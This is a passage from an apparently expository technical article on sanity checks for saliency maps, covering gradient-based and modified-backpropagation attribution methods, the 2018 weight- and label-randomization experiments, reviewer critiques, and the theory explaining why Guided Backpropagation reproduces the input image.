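# Model-randomization sanity checks for saliency maps and attribution methods

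## How saliency maps are computed and compared

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that contributed most to a neural network's output. If a network classifies a photograph as a dog, the map might highlight the ears and muzzle. An attribution method produces the map by scoring each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to the model's recommendation.

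Researchers have no correct map to check a saliency map against, so for years they judged the maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and computing the map again, a test that takes little compute. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change, but the maps from some popular methods hardly did.

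### The network and its gradient

A layered network takes its input through a series of simple steps. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants (the biases) and applies a nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole computation as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

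where $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$ and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The usual choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image. Each such grid, or filter, produces a feature map that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. This is still multiplication by weights, so the formula covers it.

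Many modern networks also have skip connections, which the formula leaves out. A skip connection adds a layer's input $h$ to its output $g(h)$, so the next layer receives $h + g(h)$. Part of the signal therefore bypasses the layer, even when the weights inside $g$ are randomized.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A trained classifier ends in one number per class, the class score or logit $S_c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

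$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

Attribution methods for classifiers usually explain a class's logit rather than its probability. The probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used logits when generating images to represent a class.

Most of the methods below start from the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, $\partial S_c/\partial x$. It has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the logit changes with that value. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. At a ReLU, the backward signal passes through if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise becomes zero. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients with respect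 to the weights, which attribution holds fixed.

### Methods that use the ordinary gradient

The gradient map is the gradient itself:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient map with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. For colour images, they took the largest absolute gradient value across the three colour channels to get one score per pixel.

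Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the value of the pixel:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Multiplying by the image also makes the map sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image alone. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues warned in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

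Both methods look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gave the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the only input a score of zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input:

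$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

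The linear model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ shows how the three methods differ. At the input $(2, 1)$, its output is 4. The gradient is $(3, -2)$ everywhere, so its average along any line is the same, and Integrated Gradients simply multiplies each input's weight by the difference between that input and its baseline.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
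| Gradient times input | 3 × 2 = 6 | −2 × 1 = −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 × (2 − 0) = 6 | −2 × (1 − 0) = −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 | −2 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 3 |

With a zero baseline, the last two methods give the same scores. With a baseline of $(1, 1)$, the scores instead divide up the difference between 4 and $f(1,1) = 1$, and $x_2$ gets 0 because it equals its baseline value. Replacing the weights with random ones, say $(-1, 2)$, changes the gradient to $(-1, 2)$, which no longer depends on the original weights. Gradient times input becomes $(-2, 2)$, which still contains the input as a factor, so a pixel with the value 0 would score 0 under any weights.

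For the linear case, Adebayo and colleagues give $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$, which is half the correct value. They include an extra factor $\alpha$ inside the integral, and $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$. The halved scores violate completeness because they would be 3 and −1, which sum to 2, while the output changed by 4. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the correct formula, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. The error does not affect the tests, because halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged and rescaling the map removes the factor.

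SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. They added random noise to the image many times and averaged the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be the gradient map or any other saliency map. In the SmoothGrad paper, maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 samples. For a linear model, averaging the gradient map has no effect, since the gradient is the same at every point.

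### Methods with rules of their own

Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), kept the ordinary condition at each ReLU, that the unit must have been active in the forward pass, and added a second: the signal arriving from above must be positive. If $a$ is the unit's forward value and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above, the signal it passes down is

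$$R' = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose an active unit receives −0.5. Ordinary backpropagation sends −0.5 on towards the input, while Guided Backpropagation sends 0. The resulting pictures are crisp, but the quantity in them is no longer the gradient of the network's output, and the rule discards evidence against the class at every ReLU. Guided Backpropagation belongs to the modified backpropagation methods, which send scores backwards through the network by their own rules.

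GradCAM stops higher up. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which still preserve the rough layout of the image, and weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2016), define

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

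The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. In VGG, a standard image network, the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which a program then enlarges to the size of the image. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, GradCAM marked the cat when asked about "cat" and the dog when asked about "dog", whereas Guided Backpropagation drew nearly the same picture for both. To get fine detail and the right animal at once, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps pixel by pixel:

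$$E_{\text{Guided GradCAM}} = E_{\text{GradCAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

where $E_{\text{GBP}}$ is the Guided Backpropagation map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to share out. It starts with the whole score at the output and divides each unit's share, its relevance $R_j$, among the units that feed it. Sarpong and Commey, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), give the basic rule, in which the shares follow the contributions $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ that each lower unit $i$ made to the upper unit $j$:

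$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but individual shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 30 and −29. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to reduce this effect, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. "LRP" is thus a family of methods that can behave quite differently. In a ReLU network without biases, applying the ε-rule to every layer gives the same scores as gradient times input once ε is negligible. This equivalence no longer holds if the network has biases or if different layers use different rules.

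### Comparing two maps

Displaying a saliency map requires choosing how to turn scores into colours. A signed map distinguishes features that counted for the class from features that counted against it, while an absolute map shows only the size of each score. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute maps clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guessed that the sign depends on context, because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can yield gradients of opposite sign for the same class. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped extreme scores at about the 99th percentile, since a few outliers can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

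The choice of sign also affects numerical comparison. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and asks how well the two rankings agree. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. For example, the four-pixel maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(4, 3, -2, -1)$ have ranks, from highest to lowest, of $(1, 4, 2, 3)$ and $(1, 2, 4, 3)$, which gives $\rho = 0.2$. Taking absolute values first makes the two maps identical and raises $\rho$ to 1.

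Spearman correlation also ignores where pixels lie. Shuffling both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) works on small windows instead. For a window $a$ in one map and the matching window $b$ in the other,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the values in a window, $\sigma^2$ their variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two windows. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. The first factor compares average brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. Averaging over all windows gives the score for the whole map, which is 1 for identical maps.

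Adebayo and colleagues used both measures, with SSIM windows of size 5, and a third that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and the average similarity was below 0.002 in absolute value on every measure. But pure noise is a weak baseline, and the choice of measure affected some of the conclusions.

### Ruling methods out

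Randomization tests can rule out an attribution method for a particular use, but a method that passes may still be unsuitable for other reasons. Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its map unchanged. Some are desirable. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues required that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores, even if their internals differ. An invariance disqualifies a method only for uses where the map needs to reflect that change. Debugging a network requires a map that depends on the weights, so a method whose map stays the same when those weights are randomized is useless for debugging, although it might still reveal something about the architecture. Explaining how scans relate to diagnoses requires a map that depends on the training labels, and the label randomization test checks for this by training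 a second network on shuffled labels.

An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes of brightness, is the limiting case of a method that ignores the model, since it needs no network, weights or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and some of the maps were strikingly similar to it. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed under randomization. When they erased everything but the edges from an image, the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps looked much as before. Visual inspection is a weak check because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" to anyone who already knows the answer. Still, resemblance to an edge detector does not by itself show that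 a method is faulty, because a trained network may really depend on outlines, and an accurate map would then show them too. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the network and checking whether the map changes.

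## The 2018 experiments with random weights and random labels

Two years before the sanity checks appeared, *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) tested whether a map depends on the unit it supposedly explains. It compared three methods on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier: the gradient map, the older DeconvNet, and a hybrid that uses the same rule at each ReLU as Guided Backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through the network and recorded which ReLUs were active and which value each pooling unit passed on as the largest in its small neighbourhood. Keeping this record fixed, they ran separate backward passes from the most active unit in a layer, another unit picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all the layer's units.

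The maps barely differed, particularly for deep layers. The gradient map and the hybrid picked out the main object in a photograph, but computing them for a different class did not shift them to a different object. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the record of the forward pass largely determines the maps, so the maps describe individual units poorly. Their experiment was already close to a weight randomization test, because starting from a random mixture of a layer's units gives the same gradient as attaching a new output unit with random weights to that layer.

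Early in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized network weights in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short workshop paper that used 200 images per dataset. They made the sweeping claim that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected that the paper had ignored the signs of the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the full paper from December 2018, reported results with and without signs, and its conclusions differed by method.

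### Randomizing the weights from the top down

Adebayo and colleagues modelled their design on statistical randomization tests, which compare a real result with the result obtained after deliberately breaking the connection under study.

Suppose a network has $L$ layers with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$, numbered from the input to the output, and let $\tilde\theta$ stand for fresh random weights. After $k$ stages of cascading randomization, the network's weights are

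$$\theta^{(k)} = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{L-k}, \tilde\theta_{L-k+1}, \dots, \tilde\theta_L)$$

At each stage, the test compares the new map $E(x; \theta^{(k)})$ with the original map $E(x; \theta)$ for the same image. At $k = 0$ the maps are identical, and at $k = L$ no learned weights remain.

The largest network in the experiment was a pretrained Inception v3, whose top five predictions include the correct ImageNet label 93.9% of the time. Because Inception v3 groups most of its layers into blocks, Adebayo and colleagues randomized it in 17 stages. They started with the layer that produces the logits, then moved through 11 blocks of mixed filters and finally the five convolutional layers nearest the image. At each stage they randomized the weights, the biases and the batch normalization variables, which rescale the signals inside a layer.

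They repeated the test with small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), two datasets of small grey-scale images in ten classes. One network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The other had three hidden layers without convolutions and reached 98.7%. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, which in the small networks had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

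The first stage already reduces the network's answers to guesses. It leaves all the features below the output layer intact but makes each class score a random mixture of them. A map for "junco" (a small songbird) then explains a score unrelated to juncos. If the map still looks the same, it does not depend on how the network turns its features into an answer, and if it is still unchanged after the last stage, it does not depend on anything the network learned.

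Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing, so a map whose scores all shrank by the same factor counted as unchanged. They computed Spearman's rank correlation for all the networks, on both signed and absolute maps. They used SSIM and the measure of edge directions, which suit photographs better than digits, only on ImageNet. They set no numerical threshold for passing. Instead, they judged methods by the look of the maps and the curves together, which leaves room for disagreement when the two conflict.

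### Which maps changed

The main example in the paper is a photograph of a junco. The table gives the results for Inception v3.

| Method | Effect of cascading randomization | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes, and signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Pass |
| GradCAM | Map changes to the eye, but SSIM is among the highest | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Outlines survive all 17 stages, and SSIM is among the highest | Fail |
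| Guided GradCAM | Outlines survive all 17 stages, and SSIM is among the highest | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Bird stays visible after several stages, but signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Neither |

Adebayo and colleagues reported no change at all for Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, on any network or dataset. This is slightly overstated, because the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the Guided Backpropagation map in the same pictures as becoming noisier, although its edges stay clear throughout. The added noise would hardly help someone looking for a fault, since a sharp outline of the bird would still suggest a working network.

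Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays and drew the Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor using the map to check the network's reasoning would have had no warning that its weights were random.

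Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to judge. Their maps still looked similar after randomization, and absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the measure of edge directions also showed this similarity. But signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both findings are correct, because the scores kept much of their pattern of sizes while their signs became unrelated to the original ones. A program could detect the damage from the signed scores, but a person looking at a map of absolute values probably could not.

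Whether the gradient passes also depends partly on the signs of its values. Adebayo and colleagues had used only absolute values in their workshop paper, and found that the rank correlation of gradient maps fell at first and then held steady while they randomized the middle blocks of Inception v3. Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient maps had also barely changed, but they judged the maps by eye and used a positive mixture of units, which avoids the sign changes that random weights introduce.

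Of the methods that passed, GradCAM has the most doubtful result. The paper's text classes it as sensitive because its maps visibly change. But on Inception v3, its SSIM curve clusters at the top with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the two methods that failed, so GradCAM would also have failed on SSIM alone. This may partly reflect how SSIM works, since it gives two blank windows a perfect score of 1. GradCAM maps are smooth and often blank in places, because the final ReLU removes negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues noted the cluster in a caption but did not discuss what it meant for their verdict.

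A Guided GradCAM map is the product of the GradCAM map and the Guided Backpropagation map, so it should change if the GradCAM map does. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. In one example, GradCAM gave a corner of the image a score of zero, but the Guided GradCAM map was not zero there. If the published experiments had the same fault, the failure of Guided GradCAM repeats the failure of Guided Backpropagation and is not separate evidence.

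### Randomizing one layer at a time

Cascading randomization has a blind spot. If a map changes completely at the first stage, the later stages cannot show whether it also depends on the lower layers, because the output layer stays random. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a second version that randomizes a single layer $l$ and leaves all the others as training left them:

$$\theta^{[l]} = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{l-1}, \tilde\theta_l, \theta_{l+1}, \dots, \theta_L)$$

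For Inception v3 they did this block by block, so almost the whole network kept its trained weights each time.

The results of randomizing one layer at a time matched those of the cascade. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized, on every network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the visible structure of the image. The single-layer test therefore rules out the possibility that the failing methods' maps ignore the output layer but reflect the learned filters in lower layers.

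Part of a network can also be reset by accident, for example when a programming error overwrites some of the weights. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of methods on this fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They found that methods which modify backpropagation to favour positive contributions do not respond to the weights of the higher layers, so they cannot reveal that those weights have been reset. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations* (2018) offers a reason for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, which is that they partially reconstruct the input image whatever class the network predicts.

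### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test uses a network trained in the ordinary way, rather than one with random weights, but on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained the network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled examples right, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images its accuracy was at chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

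Adebayo and colleagues ran the random-label test on the two small architectures, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially. GradCAM maps also changed, breaking up into more disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed this time, but the map for a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about zeros. Many values in the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained obvious. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

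Similar maps are weaker evidence of a faulty method in the label test than in the weight test. Another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. This is quite likely with MNIST, because most of each picture is black and the strokes distinguish one picture from another, whether the task is to recognize a 0 or to remember that this particular 0 carries the label 6. Accurate maps for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels could then both highlight the strokes.

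A large change is also hard to interpret by itself. Two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starting weights will usually have somewhat different gradients, and so different maps. To attribute a change to the labels, one would need to know how much the maps of two such networks differ, but Adebayo and colleagues compared only true labels with shuffled ones. They also reported no label test on ImageNet, so the test's results concern only small pictures of digits and clothes.

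### How a random network can produce an outline

Adebayo and colleagues ran two simplified experiments to find the source of the surviving structure. One concerned methods that multiply the gradient by the input. They took an ImageNet photograph $x$, drew two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$ in place of gradients, and compared the products $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$. The input dominated the products even when the random vectors changed drastically.

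If two pixels have values 200 and 2, and each is multiplied by a random number between −1 and 1, the brighter pixel will almost always have the larger product in absolute terms, but that product is as likely to be negative as positive. A map of absolute values therefore still resembles the photograph, while a ranking by signed value does not. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input showed this pattern in the weight test.

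One reviewer thought the main problem was that these products treat zero as special. That makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no stroke, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other. On this view, the surviving structure is a side effect of a questionable reference point, which is itself reason enough to avoid the methods.

The other experiment used a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the image's border, the gradient of the output $\ell$ is

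$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. The gradient is constant in even regions, where all nine are in the same state, and changes at edges, where their states differ.

A one-dimensional example with a three-weight filter shows the effect. In a row of pixels, the brightness jumps from 1 to 9. Away from the ends of the row, the filter (−1, 3, −1) activates every ReLU except the one at the last dark pixel, where the sum is −1 + 3 − 9 = −7. The opposite filter, (1, −3, 1), activates only that ReLU.

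| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient, filter (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two untrained filters give different numbers, but both maps mark the edge in the same place. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they did not derive it.

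The example also supports an objection raised in review, that a network with one convolutional layer is itself close to an edge detector, so edges in its map don't necessarily mean the method has failed. The gradients in the table are correct. With the first filter, slightly raising the last dark pixel's value would lower the output by twice as much.

### What the failures rule out

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed are unfit for debugging a network, explaining the relations it has learned, or finding outliers in the data.

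Adebayo and colleagues left open whether the same maps might reveal something about a network's architecture, which randomization does not change. Architecture can be useful even without trained weights. Their workshop paper cites an experiment in which a simple linear classifier, using features from a convolutional network with random weights, misclassified only 2% of the MNIST test digits. Other researchers have removed noise from an image, or filled in its missing parts, using a network that started from random weights and was trained on that image alone. A map that does not depend on training could still reflect the architecture, but Adebayo and colleagues would use it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

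*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) lists which methods passed and failed, but it does not rank them by quality or recommend the ones that passed. One reviewer had asked for guidance on which methods people should use in future, and another observed that the tests can expose bad explanations but cannot identify good ones. The paper closes by describing the work as a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The failures may not hold in every setting, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passes a version of the weight test on specially designed tasks.

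## The mathematics of methods that ignore later layers

The class score of a network with random weights is meaningless, yet some saliency maps of that score still clearly show the bird in the input image. A few months before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared, Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation approximately copies the input image when the weights are random. Two years later, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) identified a different cause in methods that send only positive scores backwards.

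### How Guided Backpropagation copies the image

Nie and colleagues began with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. Each of its $N$ filters $w_i$ slides over every patch $y_j$ of the image, and the class score is

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} V_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the output weight for filter $i$ at patch $j$. Every filter entry and output weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. In the backward pass, patch $j$ receives

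$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij})\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j > 0]\;w_i$$

The map is the sum of these contributions, each placed where its patch lies in the image. For the gradient map, $h(V) = V$. Guided Backpropagation has an extra ReLU in the backward pass, so $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$.

With many filters, $g_j$ is close to $N$ times its average term. The output weights and the filters are independent, so this average is a product of two factors. One is the average of $\max(V,0)$, which is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The other is the average of the filters that respond to the patch. Random filters point in every direction equally often, but the ReLU keeps only the half that point towards the patch. Within that half, the components at right angles to the patch cancel, while the components along it add up:

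$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y_j>0]\,w\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

Each patch therefore receives a copy of itself, scaled to a standard length. If all patches have about the same length, the overlapping copies add up to a multiple of the image $x$, except near the border. Neither the class nor the particular weights affect the result.

The other two methods each lack one of the two factors. DeconvNet applies the backward ReLU but does not require the unit to have been active in the forward pass.

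| Method | Average output weight passed back | Average filter passed back | Map in the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Points along the patch | Noise |
| DeconvNet | Positive | 0 | Noise |
| Guided Backpropagation | Positive | Points along the patch | Copy of the image |

For this small network, the Guided Backpropagation map is the exact gradient of a modified network in which every negative output weight is set to zero, so it explains the modified network rather than the original.

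The copy is good only if the network has enough filters to average over. To bring the average filter within an error $\epsilon$ of its expected value, the network needs on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters, where $p$ is the number of values in a patch. A 3 by 3 patch of a colour image has 27 values, so an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes the whole image as input. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, $p$ is 150,528, so the same error requires about 15 million units.

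Nie and colleagues tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, the Guided Backpropagation map showed the cat, while the other two methods gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three gave noise. Even with the photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. The picture thus depends on local connections as well as the backward ReLU.

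Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, makes DeconvNet behave the same way. The largest value usually comes from an active unit, so pooling restores most of the condition that DeconvNet drops. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, the cat appeared in the DeconvNet map too. Pooling doesn't fully restore the condition, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

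The result is similar in deeper networks. In a deep random network, the signal reaching the first convolutional layer from above is a sum of many random terms, so it behaves approximately like the random output weights $V_{ij}$. This approximation assumes that each weight is independent of whether its own unit is active, which is reasonable in wide layers. In a random VGG-16, a version of VGG with 16 layers of weights, both Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

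### From random to trained weights

The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, whose filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and higher layers remove more patches. The map is then a partial copy of the image, missing much of the background.

To explain why this partial copy hardly depends on the class, Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly the same. They inferred that all units in the layer send back nearly the same picture, so any positive mixture of units does too. The inference is loose, since two units can have identical histograms even if their large weights are on different features.

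The experiments better support the trained case. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for gradient maps than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two stayed almost the same.

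They then loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, the Guided Backpropagation map lost more of the background. Once the convolutional layers were trained, using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers barely changed the map. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, but randomizing only one in the last group left it clean.

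Guided Backpropagation maps therefore depend on learned weights, but mainly on those in layers near the image. This conflicts with the report by Adebayo and colleagues that the maps did not change. Sixt and colleagues obtained different Guided Backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the 2018 code, which had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical when the early layers were randomized. The failure at the upper layers still stands, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with other software. However, the bug invalidates the claim that these maps also ignore the lower layers, and it makes the 2018 single-layer results for both methods doubtful.

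### Why a single random convolution outlines edges

The theorem predicts noise for the gradient map of a random network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient of a single random convolution outlines edges. The results differ because Adebayo and colleagues summed the filter's responses, which set every output weight to +1. Nothing cancelled, so the change in active ReLUs at each edge remained visible.

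With many random filters and all output weights equal to 1, the averaging argument applies to the ordinary gradient as well. The average response of a random filter to a patch is $s\lVert y_j\rVert/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the network's output is approximately

$$\frac{N s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j \lVert y_j\rVert$$

The gradient of $\lVert y_j\rVert$ is $y_j/\lVert y_j\rVert$, the same scaled copy of the patch as before. Here the copy is an accurate explanation, because the network computes the total length of the patches. So a correct map for a random network can look like the photograph. Guided Backpropagation is wrong because it produces this picture even when negative output weights should cancel it.

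### When only positive scores flow back

Many versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the backward ReLU but discard negative evidence in another way. They divide a unit's relevance only among the lower units that contributed positively. With the same contributions $z_{ij}$ as in the basic LRP rule, and $z^+ = \max(z, 0)$, this "$z^+$-rule" is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

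LRP's developers call it the α1β0 rule. Excitation Backpropagation also uses it, and so does Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework meant to justify LRP mathematically.

For a given image, the fractions form a matrix $Z_l^+$ for each layer $l$, and none of its entries is negative. The whole backward pass is then a product of matrices applied to a starting vector $v$, which marks the class to explain:

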